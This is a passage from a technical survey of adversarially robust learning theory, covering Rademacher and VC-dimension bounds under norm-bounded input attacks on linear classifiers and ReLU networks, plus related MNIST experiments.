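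AdvRad_S(F) = E sup [ −⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖_{r*} ].   (B)

The class contains −w whenever it contains w, and both have the same norm. Substituting −w for w in (B) gives

AdvRad_S(F) = E sup [ ⟨w, u⟩ + εv‖w‖_{r*} ].   (C)

We average (A) and (C). The sum of two suprema is at least the supremum of the sum, where the attack terms cancel and leave E sup ⟨w, u⟩. This equals the ordinary complexity, because multiplying a random sign by a label gives another random sign. So AdvRad_S(F) ≥ Rad_S(F).

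Averaging (B) and (C) instead cancels the scores and leaves ε · E sup v‖w‖_{r*}. As in the proof of Khim and Loh's lemma, only positive values of v contribute. The largest dual norm in the class is WD, so this expression equals εWD times half the mean of |v|. By Khintchine's inequality, the mean of |Σ σ_i| is between √(n/2) and √n. The √(n/2) limit gives the second lower bound. The upper bound follows from splitting the supremum in (C) into its two parts and using the √n limit.

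The factor √2 comes from very small samples. The mean of |Σ σ_i| is √n for n = 1 and √(n/2) for n = 2. For large n it is close to 0.80√n, so the attack term alone is about 0.40 εWD/√n.

The original proof by Yin and colleagues mistakenly replaces the supremum with an explicit formula that assumes each weight has the same sign as the matching entry of u. The best weight may instead be zero, in which case the formula overestimates the supremum and can't justify a lower bound. For example, with a single training input x = 0 in one dimension, the supremum is 0 for one sign and εW for the other, so the complexity is εW/2, but the formula gives εW. Their theorem still holds because it doesn't specify c, and the argument above proves it with c = 1/(2√2), or about 0.35.

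### When the dimension drops out

D equals 1 exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1, which is the same as p ≤ r*. With d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, D has these values:

| Attack norm | Weights limited in ℓ_1 | in ℓ_2 | in ℓ_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ_2 | 1 | 1 | √d = 28 |
| ℓ_∞ | 1 | √d = 28 | d = 784 |

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that a learner should penalize an ℓ_p norm of the weights with p between 1 and r*. Against an ℓ_2 attack, the usual penalty on the Euclidean norm is enough. Against an ℓ_∞ attack, only the ℓ_1 norm satisfies the condition. Even then, only the attack term loses its dependence on d, because the ordinary complexity of the ℓ_1 class still contains a factor of √(2 log(2d)).

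Consider an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1 on a classifier trained on n = 60,000 images with d = 784. For p = 2 the attack term is

0.1 × 28 × W / (2 × 245) ≈ 0.0057W,

and for p = 1 it is about 0.0002W. For p = ∞ it would be 0.16W. In the risk bound these numbers are multiplied by 2/γ. With W = 10 and γ = 1, the attack then adds 0.11 to the bound on the error rate for p = 2 and 0.004 for p = 1.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the ℓ_1 norm, because the same W defines very different classes under different norms. A dense weight vector whose 784 entries are all 1/28 or −1/28 has Euclidean norm 1 but ℓ_1 norm 784/28 = 28. An ℓ_1 class that contains it needs W = 28, and the attack term is then 28 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.0057, the same as before. The ℓ_1 bound helps only if the trained weights have a small ℓ_1 norm.

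The choice of norm also depends on the ordinary complexity. Suppose the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and each image has Euclidean norm 10. For weights of Euclidean norm 1, the bound on the ordinary complexity is 10/√n, or 0.041, and the attack raises the total to 0.047. If s of the weights are nonzero and equal in size, their ℓ_1 norm is √s. The total for the ℓ_1 class is then about 0.016√s, nearly all of it from the ordinary complexity. This is smaller than the total for the ℓ_2 class only when s is at most 8.

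Limiting both norms avoids this conflict. Khim and Loh's lemma allows this, with the Euclidean norm in the ordinary term and the ℓ_1 norm in the attack term. For 50 equal weights, these terms are 0.041 and 0.0014. The saving is modest in this example because the attack term was already a small part of the total.

Geometrically, the factor √d arises under an ℓ_∞ attack because an attacker who shifts each of d coordinates by ε moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, which is 2.8 for ε = 0.1 and d = 784. At a fixed ε, the attacker therefore becomes stronger as d grows. If the input norm R also grows like √d, as it does for images with more pixels of the same brightness, the ordinary bound WR/√n grows at the same rate. The contrast between a dimension-free ordinary bound and a dimension-dependent adversarial one therefore depends on R staying fixed.

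### Several classes

With K classes, let each class have a weight vector w_k with ‖w_k‖_p ≤ W. For ℓ_∞ attacks, Yin and colleagues bound the error rate under attack by the share of training points whose worst-case margin is at most γ, plus the usual confidence term, plus

(2WK/γ) · [ ε√K d^{1−1/p}/√n + (1/n) Σ_k E‖Σ_{i: y_i = k} σ_i x_i‖_{p*} ].

The training share uses the exact attack, which can reduce the true class y's lead in score over another class k by up to ε‖w_k − w_y‖_1. Khim and Loh's transform overstates this reduction because it treats each score separately.

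The complexity term can still make the bound vacuous, even though the training data are treated exactly. With ten classes, W = 1, γ = 1, p = 2, and the values of d, n and ε from the image example, the attack part is 0.72. For inputs with Euclidean norm R, the other part is at most 2WRK^{3/2}/(γ√n), or 2.6 for R = 10, so the bound is vacuous. Khim and Loh's complexity term gives 0.46 for the attack and 3.3 for the rest. It grows linearly in K, rather than as K^{3/2}, but has larger constants. With p = 1, the attack part falls from 0.72 to 0.026, though the same warning about dense weights applies.

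Yin and colleagues prove no matching lower bound for several classes. The dimension factor could therefore be a feature of their upper bound alone.

### Experiments on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions, that an ℓ_1 penalty shrinks the robust generalization gap and that a higher dimension widens it. They used MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. For the linear experiments, they trained a ten-class classifier on only 1,000 images to make the gap easier to see. They minimized the cross-entropy loss on attacked images plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Because the model is linear, they could compute the attack exactly.

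They ran the training ten times for each pair of ε and λ, with a new sample of 1,000 images each time. The gap fell as λ increased. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the ℓ_1 norm is better than the ℓ_2 norm, since the experiment didn't include an ℓ_2 penalty. Almost any penalty that shrinks the weights should reduce the gap. A very large λ drives all weights to zero, which leaves almost no gap but makes the classifier useless. Showing that the ℓ_1 norm is the better choice would require comparing penalties at equal error on the attacked training images, or comparing test errors instead of gaps.

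To test the other prediction, they set λ = 0 and changed the number of pixels while keeping the Euclidean norm of every image the same. To get 196 pixels, they replaced each 2 × 2 patch with values a, b, c and e by one pixel of value √(a² + b² + c² + e²). To get 3,136 pixels, they replaced each pixel of value a by four pixels of value a/2. The gap grew with the dimension.

Enlarging the images from 784 to 3,136 pixels at a fixed ε gives the same learning problem as doubling ε on the original images. Suppose the classifier gives the same weight t to all four copies of a pixel with original value a. Each copy has value a/2, so together they add 2ta to the score, and the attacker can change that by 4|t|ε. A single original pixel with weight 2t also adds 2ta, but the attacker needs a radius of 2ε to change it by 4|t|ε. Uneven weights of the same sign don't alter the comparison, and mixed signs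 only help the attacker. For p = 2, the bound has the same property because it depends on ε and d only through ε√d. The experiment supports this part of the theory, but it can't separate an effect of dimension from an effect of attack strength.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, built on this design using a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and found the opposite trend, with a larger gap in accuracy at 196 pixels than at 3,136. Training again used 1,000 MNIST images and ten runs per setting. Chu's attack takes a single gradient step and keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so it may miss errors that a full search would find. Convolutional layers also apply the same small set of weights at every position, whereas a linear classifier has a separate weight for each pixel. Chu's result therefore doesn't contradict the linear theorem, but it is a reason not to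 assume that the trend carries over to networks.

Yin and colleagues also trained a four-layer network on the whole MNIST training set, using projected gradient descent as the attack. The gap again fell as λ rose. The linear theorem doesn't cover this network, and the gap was measured only under that attack. The experiment is best read as a check on whether the advice to use an ℓ_1 penalty carries over in practice, and it lacks the same comparison as the earlier experiment.

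### A measure on which the attack adds nothing

Chu also gives a theoretical argument that seems to contradict the lower bounds. Under a measure called concave complexity, an attacked class of linear functions is never more complex than the original class. The measure describes how fast the functions can change as an input moves:

1. For a function h and a distance t, find the largest increase in h that moving one training input by at most t can cause.
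2. Take the smallest concave function of t that is never below this increase.
3. Take the supremum over all functions in the class.

A linear score increases by at most t‖w‖_{r*}, which is already concave in t, so the concave complexity of the class F is tWD. The attack subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖_{r*}, from the margin at every input. This doesn't affect how fast the margin changes, so the complexity stays at tWD.

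Rademacher complexity does depend on such constants. For example, the class of constant functions x ↦ b with |b| ≤ 1 has zero concave complexity, but its Rademacher complexity is the mean of |Σ σ_i|/n, about 0.08 for n = 100, because the maximizing b is the sign of the sum. In an attacked linear class, the constant ε‖w‖_{r*} plays the role of b, which produces the extra term in the theorems of Yin, Awasthi and their colleagues. Chu also recovers their upper bounds on Rademacher complexity, apart from the factor 1/2.

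The two results are therefore compatible. Chu's measure still depends on the dimension through the factor D, which is present even without an attack. With p = 2, d = 784 and distances in the ℓ_∞ norm, the concave complexity at t = 0.1 is 2.8W with or without an attacker.

The comparison also applies only to the scores. With a ramp loss, the attack can increase concave complexity, because the shift may move a point from the flat part of the loss to the slope. For example, with one input x = 3 labeled +1, weights between −1 and 1, γ = 1 and t = 0.5, the complexity of the losses is 0.17 without an attack and at least 0.5 with an attack of radius 2.5.

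If the type-1 Wasserstein distance between the true distribution and the training sample is at most t, then the concave complexity at t bounds the generalization gap of every function in the class. In high dimension this distance shrinks only like n^{−1/d}. For d = 784 and n = 60,000, n^{−1/d} is 0.986, compared with 0.004 for 1/√n, and halving it would take 2^784 times as many examples. In Chu's linear example, changing a label also has infinite transport cost, so the distance is finite only if the sample contains the labels in exactly their true proportions. For linear classifiers, the Rademacher bounds remain far more useful.

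### Complexity, uniform guarantees and one trained classifier

Chu's observation about constants still raises a question about the lower bounds. The constant ε‖w‖_{r*} contributes equally to the expected margin and the training average, so it cancels in the gap between them. The largest gap in the class is therefore the same with and without an attack, even when the attack increases the Rademacher complexity.

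The extra term enters in the last step of the proof of the generalization theorem, which splits the supremum in two. Before the split, the random signs multiply differences between a training pair and a ghost pair, so any constant shift cancels. After the split, each half contains only one of the pairs, so the shift remains. The general lower bound on the largest gap, quoted earlier, doesn't show that the gap must include this term, because the bound subtracts 1/√n from the complexity and the shift alone contributes less than that once the margins are scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

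With a ramp loss the shift no longer cancels, but its effect has a limit. Let p = 2 and let every input have Euclidean norm at most R, so that no margin exceeds WR. If ε‖w‖_{r*} is larger than WR, the attack makes every margin negative and the loss is 1 everywhere. Replacing the shift by WR would give the same losses. The proof of the upper bound, together with the contraction lemma, then shows that the complexity of the worst-case ramp losses is at most

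(1/γ) · [ WR/√n + min{εWD, WR}/(2√n) ].

This is never more than 1.5 times the ordinary bound WR/(γ√n), however large d is. For R = 10 and an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1, this limit takes effect only when d exceeds 10,000, so it doesn't change the numbers for 784 pixels. But it shows that the unlimited growth with d in the lower bounds is a property of the class of margins and need not hold for the losses. The contraction lemma can't transfer this growth to the losses, because it gives only an upper bound for them.

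Even a lower bound for the losses would limit only uniform guarantees, which must hold for every function in the class, not just the one that training returns. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound concerns Rademacher complexity and not generalization itself, although they offer it as evidence that robust generalization can be hard. It is weak evidence about any particular trained classifier.

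The factor of 28 in the ℓ_2 class comes from dense weight vectors. If training returns a vector with Euclidean norm 1 and ℓ_1 norm 2, that factor does not apply to it. To prove a bound that reflects this without fixing the ℓ_1 norm in advance, one can apply the theorem to 20 classes with ℓ_1 limits 1, 2, 4 and so on, each with failure probability δ/20, and then use the smallest class that contains the trained classifier. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, this raises the confidence term from 0.020 to 0.025.

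## VC dimension and the number of examples robust learning needs

The VC dimension V of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter, meaning label in every possible way. It depends only on which labelings the class can produce, not on the size of the weights as norm-based bounds do, so it applies to any set of two-class classifiers. Half-planes have V = 3 because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be shattered. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them, and if the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In d dimensions, half-spaces have V = d + 1.

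Without an attack, V largely determines how many examples learning takes. Suppose some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the learner must reach an error of at most α with probability 1 − δ on any data distribution. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) quotes a lower bound of order (V + log(1/δ))/α examples. Any rule that returns a classifier from the class with no training errors needs a number of examples within a factor of log(1/α) of this bound.

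### Shattering under attack

*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) extended the definition of VC dimension to attacked inputs. Within the attack ball around an input, a classifier predicts +1 throughout, −1 throughout, or a mixture. If it predicts a mixture, the attacker can cause an error whatever the label is. The adversarial VC dimension A is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the class produces every pattern of robustly right and wrong answers. Robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM) picks a member of the class with the fewest errors on the attacked training set. It comes within α of the best member after order (A log(A/α) + log(1/δ))/α² examples.

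For half-spaces, A = d + 1 under every ℓ_r attack, the same as with no attack. The proof that A is at most d + 1 follows.

1. Scale each classifier so that ‖w‖_{r*} = 1 (or, if w = 0, so that |b| exceeds ε). It is then robustly right on example i exactly when its margin y_i(⟨w, x_i⟩ + b) exceeds ε.
2. The list of n margins is a linear function of the d + 1 numbers in w and b, so all such lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most d + 1.
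3. If n > d + 1, some nonzero vector u is orthogonal to this subspace. Choose its sign so that its entries add up to at least 0.
4. Suppose a classifier were right exactly where u_i > 0. Subtracting ε from its margins would give a list z with Σ u_i z_i > 0. But orthogonality makes this sum equal to −ε Σ u_i, which is at most 0. So no classifier produces the pattern.

In the other direction, d + 1 suitable points remain shattered if they lie far enough apart. If an attacker can change one coordinate without limit, the dimension A falls to d, because any classifier that gives that coordinate nonzero weight can be forced into an error on every example.

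An ℓ_∞ attack adds a factor √d to the norm-based bound for Euclidean weights but leaves the VC bound unchanged. These results are consistent because the two bounds depend on d differently without an attack. To keep the norm-based complexity fixed without an attack, n must grow like (WR/γ)², whatever d is. The attack adds a requirement of order (εW/γ)²d. The VC bound does not use margins, so it requires order d examples even without an attack. For 784 pixels and 60,000 examples, √((d + 1)/n) is 0.11 before constants, at every ε.

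For other classes A can far exceed V. Cullina and colleagues consider classifiers on the grid of integer points in d dimensions, each of which predicts +1 at a single point and −1 everywhere else. Since no classifier predicts +1 at two points, V = 1. Suppose the attacks are ℓ_∞ with radius 1, and the examples are (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane, both labelled −1. Under attack, the classifier with its +1 at (0, 0) is wrong on both examples, the one with its +1 at (1, 1) is right on both, the one at (0, 1) is wrong only on the first, and the one at (1, 0) is wrong only on the second. The classifiers therefore shatter the two examples, and the same construction shatters d examples in d dimensions.

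This construction is a problem for only one way of choosing a classifier, robust ERM. If there are 100 such examples, all equally likely, and 50 are in the training set, robust ERM may return a classifier that is right on those 50 and wrong on the rest. But a rule that chooses a classifier from the same class with the +1 far from all the training points would make no errors on these data.

### When every member of the class is a bad choice

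A proper learner must return a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may return any function. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a class on which every proper learner fails to learn robustly.

Suppose the learner will receive two examples. Take six points with disjoint attack balls, all labeled +1. The class has 15 classifiers, one for each pair of points. Each classifier predicts −1 at one location inside each of its pair's two balls, and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers predict −1 at the same location. Shattering two locations would require one classifier that predicts −1 at both and another that predicts −1 at only one of them, so V is at most 1.

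If the data come from four of the six points with equal probability, the classifier for the remaining pair has zero adversarial error. The learner receives at most two of the four points and has no information about which of the others can occur. Any classifier it returns from the class is vulnerable at two points. Even if neither is in the training set, on average one of them is among the four that occur, so the average adversarial error is 1/4.

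For n examples, the construction uses 3n points and classifiers that are vulnerable at n of them. Every proper learner then has a distribution on which its adversarial error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although some classifier in the class has zero adversarial error. Combining these constructions for all n gives a single class, still with V ≤ 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples. This result applies to adversarial training with any surrogate loss or weight penalty, even with perfect optimization.

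The classifiers are artificial, with isolated exceptional points. For half-spaces, however, robust ERM succeeds with a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the classes defined by common neural networks have the same problem.

### A limited number of perturbations

The construction also needs each ball to contain many points, because it must include a separate point for every classifier that is vulnerable there, and the number of these classifiers grows exponentially with n. If the attacker has only k options for each input, proper learning becomes possible again.

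Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018) proved in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* that on the order of (V k log k + log(1/δ))/α² examples suffice. Their algorithm treats learning as a game between a learner, who mixes several classifiers, and an attacker, who mixes perturbations. Their bound also applies to robust ERM.

A counting argument gives a much better dependence on k. If each example has k options, n examples give at most nk inputs. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension V can label these in at most (enk/V)^V ways, where e ≈ 2.718. Shattering n examples takes 2^n patterns, so A is at most of order V log k. For images with 784 pixels and attacks of up to eight brightness steps in either direction, k can reach 17^784. Its natural logarithm is about 2,200, so even this bound is large. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes need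 the factor log k.

### Voting instead of choosing

In the six-point example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers predicts +1 everywhere, because at most one of them predicts −1 at any location. The vote has zero adversarial error on every distribution in the example, but it isn't in the class.

Montasser and colleagues turned voting into a general method. They run robust ERM on many small subsets of the training data and combine the results by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The final vote makes no robust errors on the training set, and a fixed procedure can rebuild it from only s of the n examples. The other examples then work almost like test data, and with probability at least 1 − δ the adversarial error is at most

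(s ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s).

For s = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.094. In general s is of order V·V\*, where V\* is the dual VC dimension, meaning the VC dimension when inputs and classifiers swap roles. For half-spaces V\* is of order V, but for some classes it is as large as 2^{V+1} − 1, so this bound on the number of examples could be exponential in V.

Two papers removed the exponential factor. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) both proved that order (V + log(1/δ))/α examples suffice for any attack if some member of the class has zero adversarial error. Without that assumption, Hanneke and Shaeiri need order (V + log(1/δ))/α² examples to come within α of the best member, while Montasser's bound has extra logarithmic factors. Without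 those extra factors, the rates are the same as for ordinary learning. No bound that holds for all attacks can improve on them by more than a constant factor, because ordinary learning is the case where the attacker does nothing.

Both methods use bagging, a vote among classifiers trained on random parts of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri's basic version runs robust ERM on every subset of the training set and takes a majority vote. In the proof, q is the number of examples that the vote would get wrong if they were left out of training, and we fix one successful attack for each.

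- Among the subsets that omit a given one of these q examples, at least half lead to a classifier that the fixed attack fools. The subsets that contain it never do. So at least a quarter of all subsets fail on each of the q attacks.
- It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets fail on q/5 or more of the attacks.
- For q > V, the class can produce at most (eq/V)^V patterns of failure on the q attacks. Some pattern with at least q/5 failures must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/V)^V) of all subsets.
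- But every subset with that pattern omits all the examples on which it fails, and at most a fraction 2^{−q/5} of subsets do so.

The last two statements contradict each other if q is larger than 60V. A left-out example has the same distribution as a new one, so the expected adversarial error after n − 1 examples is at most 60V/n. For linear classifiers on 784 pixels and n = 60,000, this bound is 0.79, so even the optimal rate gives a weak guarantee at this size.

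The exact vote also takes 2^n training runs. Montasser's version needs only order V\* + log(1/δ) runs. For some classes, any algorithm that relies on robust ERM needs at least V\* runs, however many examples it has, whereas ordinary learning needs only three.

A finite V is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, only constant classifiers can be robust, so learning is easy even when V is infinite. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that a dimension characterizing robust learnability has been known since 2022, but its definition uses a graph that may be infinite.

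### A lower bound for every learner

For some distributions, an attack can raise the number of examples that every learner, proper or improper, needs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally likely classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means θ and −θ and standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The length of θ is about √d, and σ is a small constant times d^{1/4}.

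One example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. The learner uses the weight vector w = y_1x_1, which is a noisy copy of θ. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. The margin on new examples then averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the error is below 0.1%. But the noise raises the ℓ_1 norm of w to about 40,700, so an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.25 lowers every margin by about 10,200 and the classifier gets about half of new examples wrong. Averaging y_ix_i over four examples halves the noise in w. The attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and the adversarial error is below 0.1%.

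For ε between d^{−1/4}/4 and 1/4, averaging on the order of ε²√d examples is enough for an adversarial error of 1%. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that when θ is random with independent standard Gaussian entries, every learning algorithm given fewer than on the order of ε²√d/log d examples has an expected adversarial error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2.

The stated limit on n follows from an attack that requires knowing only the training data, not the classifier. Conditional on the training data, a new input with label +1 has a Gaussian distribution with some mean z, and an input with label −1 has the same distribution with mean −z. Shifting the first kind by −z and the second by z makes the two distributions identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attacker can make this shift if no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value. The entries have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)),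 and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 log d) times that. Requiring this to be at most ε gives the limit on n.

The theorem describes growth with d, and its effect appears only when d is large. With ε = 0.25 and σ = d^{1/4}/2, d must reach a few million before the shift is typically small enough after one example. The theorem is consistent with the results of 2026, which concern the worst distribution for each class. For half-spaces, that worst case already requires order d examples without an attack, far more than √d. The Gaussian data are unusually easy to learn from without an attack, and the attack removes part of that advantage.

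The number of examples needed depends heavily on the data distribution. In a second model, every input coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithm, at attack radii proportional to d^{−1/4}. This lower bound applies only to linear classifiers. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 needs just one example, because rounding undoes any ℓ_∞ attack with ε < 1. In experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

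*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the exact best adversarial error for each n, and the rule that attains it, in a generalization of the Gaussian problem with random θ. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) dropped the assumption of a random θ and allowed any covariance and any attack norm. They found that the smallest achievable excess over the best adversarial error is of order e^{−r²/8} d/n, up to lower-order terms in r. Here r is twice the distance, in units of the noise, from θ to the nearest point of an attack ball around the origin. The attack has the same effect as moving the class means closer together. For σ = 1, ‖θ‖_2 = 3 and an ℓ_2 attack of radius 1, the attack lowers r from 6 to 4, so reaching the same excess error takes about e^{2.5} ≈ 12 times as many examples.

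Their analysis also shows that simple averaging generally keeps some excess error however much data it uses, even though it reaches 1% error in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues. As n grows, the average tends to θ, the best direction without an attack. But for equal, independent noise and an ℓ_∞ attack, the best robust weights come from moving each entry of θ toward zero by ε and setting entries with magnitude below ε to zero.

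The extra examples do not need labels. Dan and colleagues cite several papers from 2019 showing that, with enough unlabelled data, achieving high robust accuracy requires no more labelled examples than ordinary learning. In the Gaussian model, a learner can estimate θ up to its sign from unlabelled inputs, then use a few labels to determine the sign.

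## Neural networks: the tree transform

An attack on a linear classifier lowers every margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖_{r*}. Neural networks have no such formula, because a shift of the input also changes which units are active. Khim and Loh therefore replace the network f with another function Tf, the tree transform. The loss of Tf is at least the worst-case loss of f, and its complexity is much easier to bound.

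### Why the worst input has no formula

The most common activation function is the ReLU, s(z) = max(0, z). The linear formula can fail with only two ReLUs. The network f(x) = s(x) + s(−x) computes the absolute value of a single number x, and its slope at x = 0.05 is 1. If that example has label +1 and the attack has radius 0.1, the linear formula predicts a lowest score of 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05. The true lowest score is 0, at x′ = 0. An attacker who moved left by the whole radius would reach x′ = −0.05, where the score is 0.05 again.

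A ReLU network is linear on any region where the same units stay active, but an attack ball can overlap very many regions. Awasthi and colleagues derived the worst ℓ_2 attack on a network with one hidden layer, for inputs of norm at least ε. Their formula requires knowing which units have a positive, zero or negative input at the worst point. With 500 units there are 3^500 such combinations, although many are geometrically impossible. They also note that checking whether a given network is robust at a given input is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

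### Moving the worst case inside the network

Take an example with label +1, so that the attacker wants the lowest score. Let the last hidden layer have units with inputs z_k(x) and output weights c_k. The network is then f(x) = Σ_k c_k s(z_k(x)), and

min over x′ of Σ_k c_k s(z_k(x′)) ≥ Σ_k [ min over x′ of c_k s(z_k(x′)) ].

The worst drop in a sum is at most the sum of the worst drops in its terms, because the real attacker must use one x′ for the whole sum, while each term on the right-hand side has its own.

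The activation s never decreases, so the minimum can also move inside it with no approximation. The term c_k s(z_k) is smallest where z_k is smallest if c_k is positive, and where z_k is largest if c_k is negative.

Each z_k is a weighted sum of units in the layer below, so we apply the same two steps again, swapping minimum and maximum at every negative weight. The process stops at the first layer, where a unit's input is a linear function a·x. Over the allowed perturbations of x, its smallest value is a·x − ε‖a‖_{r*} and its largest is a·x + ε‖a‖_{r*}.

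Whether a first-layer unit takes its smallest or largest value depends on the path from that unit to the output. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights after the first layer. For label +1, the unit takes its smallest value on a positive path and its largest on a negative path. For label −1, the reverse holds.

### Two hidden layers of two units

Let a_1 and a_2 be the weight vectors of the first-layer units, b_kj the weight from first-layer unit j to second-layer unit k, and c_k the output weights. Then

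f(x) = Σ_k c_k s( Σ_j b_kj s(a_j·x) )

Tf(x, y) = Σ_k c_k s( Σ_j b_kj s( a_j·x − y · sgn(c_k b_kj) · ε‖a_j‖_{r*} ) ).

Each of the four paths has its own perturbation. Drawn separately, the paths form a tree with the output at its root, which gives the transform its name.

For a numerical example, write the input as (u, v) and let

h_1 = s(u + v), h_2 = s(u − v), f = s(h_1 + h_2) − s(h_1 − h_2).

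At (1.5, 0.5), h_1 = 2 and h_2 = 1, so the score is 3 − 1 = 2. Both first-layer units have dual norm 2, so an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1 can move their inputs by up to 0.2. For label +1, the four paths are as follows.

| Path | Sign | Input used on this path | Value of the first-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 through the sum | + | (1.4, 0.4) | 1.8 |
| h_2 through the sum | + | (1.4, 0.6) | 0.8 |
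| h_1 through the difference | − | (1.6, 0.6) | 2.2 |
| h_2 through the difference | + | (1.4, 0.6) | 0.8 |

The transform gives (1.8 + 0.8) − (2.2 − 0.8) = 1.2. The true worst score is higher, at 1.6. All units are active near this input, so f equals 2(u − v) there and reaches its minimum at (1.4, 0.6).

The whole loss of 0.4 comes from the second round of the argument. The first round gives the two second-layer units separate perturbations. The smallest sum is 2u = 2.8 and the largest difference is 2v = 1.2, so the result is still 1.6. The second round treats h_1 as 1.8 on one path and 2.2 on another, but no single input produces both values.

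The version above corrects several small errors in the paper's formulas. The number of paths through hidden layers of J_1, …, J_L units is J_1 · J_2 ⋯ J_L, but the printed product leaves out J_1. The product that defines a path's sign runs one layer too far, to a weight matrix that does not exist. The printed formula for two hidden layers also lacks a sign inside the supremum. Without that sign, the 1.8 in the first row of the table would be −2.2.

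### How loose the transform can be

The network f(x) = s(x) − s(x) is zero everywhere, so no attack can change its output. But its two paths have opposite signs, so at x = 1 with ε = 0.1 and label +1, the transform gives s(0.9) − s(1.1) = −0.2.

Larger weights that cancel can give a robust classifier a high transformed loss. The network 11s(x) − 10s(x) equals x for positive inputs, so at x = 1 the attack lowers its score from 1 to 0.9. The transformed score is 11 × 0.9 − 10 × 1.1 = −1.1. With the ramp loss of width 1, the true worst-case loss is 0.1, but the transformed loss is 1.

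The transform is exact when the same input is the worst for every path. This happens under an ℓ_∞ attack if no weight is negative, because lowering every coordinate then lowers every unit. It also happens in a network with one unit per layer, which has only one path.

The looseness can grow exponentially with depth. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes it as multiplying from layer to layer, and a chain of reflections shows how. Suppose every weight matrix replaces (u, v) by (u + v, u − v)/√2 and the activation is the identity, which satisfies all the assumptions. Two such layers return the original input, so after 20 layers the first coordinate is still u, and an ℓ_∞ attack can move it by only ε. But the transform combines the absolute values of the possible changes, so each layer multiplies them by √2. After 20 layers the transformed score has moved by 2^10 ε = 1,024ε.

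### Assumptions and the complexity bound

Let the network have L hidden layers and therefore L + 1 weight matrices W_1, …, W_{L+1}. (Some other papers count the matrices instead and call that number the depth.) The assumptions are:

- The activation never decreases, has slope at most 1, and is zero at zero. The ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent qualify. The logistic sigmoid does not, since it equals 1/2 at zero.
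- Every row of W_1 has Euclidean norm at most M₂ and dual norm at most M.
- Each later matrix has a limit on its ℓ_∞ operator norm, the largest ℓ_1 norm of a row. The product of these limits is P.
- Every training input has Euclidean norm at most R.

Khim and Loh's lemma then reads

Rad_S(TF) ≤ P · (M₂R + Mε) · (√(2L log 2) + 1)/√n,

where TF is the class of transformed networks. They limit the Frobenius norm of W_1 instead of its largest row norm, but their proof uses only the rows, so the version with M₂ is valid and often smaller. Neither the number of units nor the input dimension d appears explicitly. Under an ℓ_∞ attack, though, M limits the ℓ_1 norm of the first-layer rows, which can be √d times their Euclidean norm, as with linear classifiers.

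### Layer peeling

The proof removes one layer at a time, a technique known as layer peeling. Consider the output layer with weights c_k.

1. Exchanging the order of summation turns Σ_i σ_i Σ_k c_k s(z_k(x_i)) into Σ_k c_k [Σ_i σ_i s(z_k(x_i))]. This is at most ‖c‖_1 times the largest absolute value of the inner sums.
2. Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2. Either the sum or its negative is positive, and both have the same distribution because the signs σ_i are symmetric.
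3. The contraction lemma removes the activation s, since its slope is at most 1 and it is zero at zero.

This leaves the complexity of networks with one fewer hidden layer, multiplied by 2‖c‖_1. Repeating the step L times gives a linear function multiplied by 2^L P. Neyshabur and colleagues obtained a bound with this exponential factor in 2015. The factor of 2 per layer is generally unavoidable in the contraction step.

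Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, found a way around it by peeling inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

n · Rad_S(TF) ≤ (1/λ) log E sup exp( λ Σ_i σ_i Tf(x_i, y_i) ).

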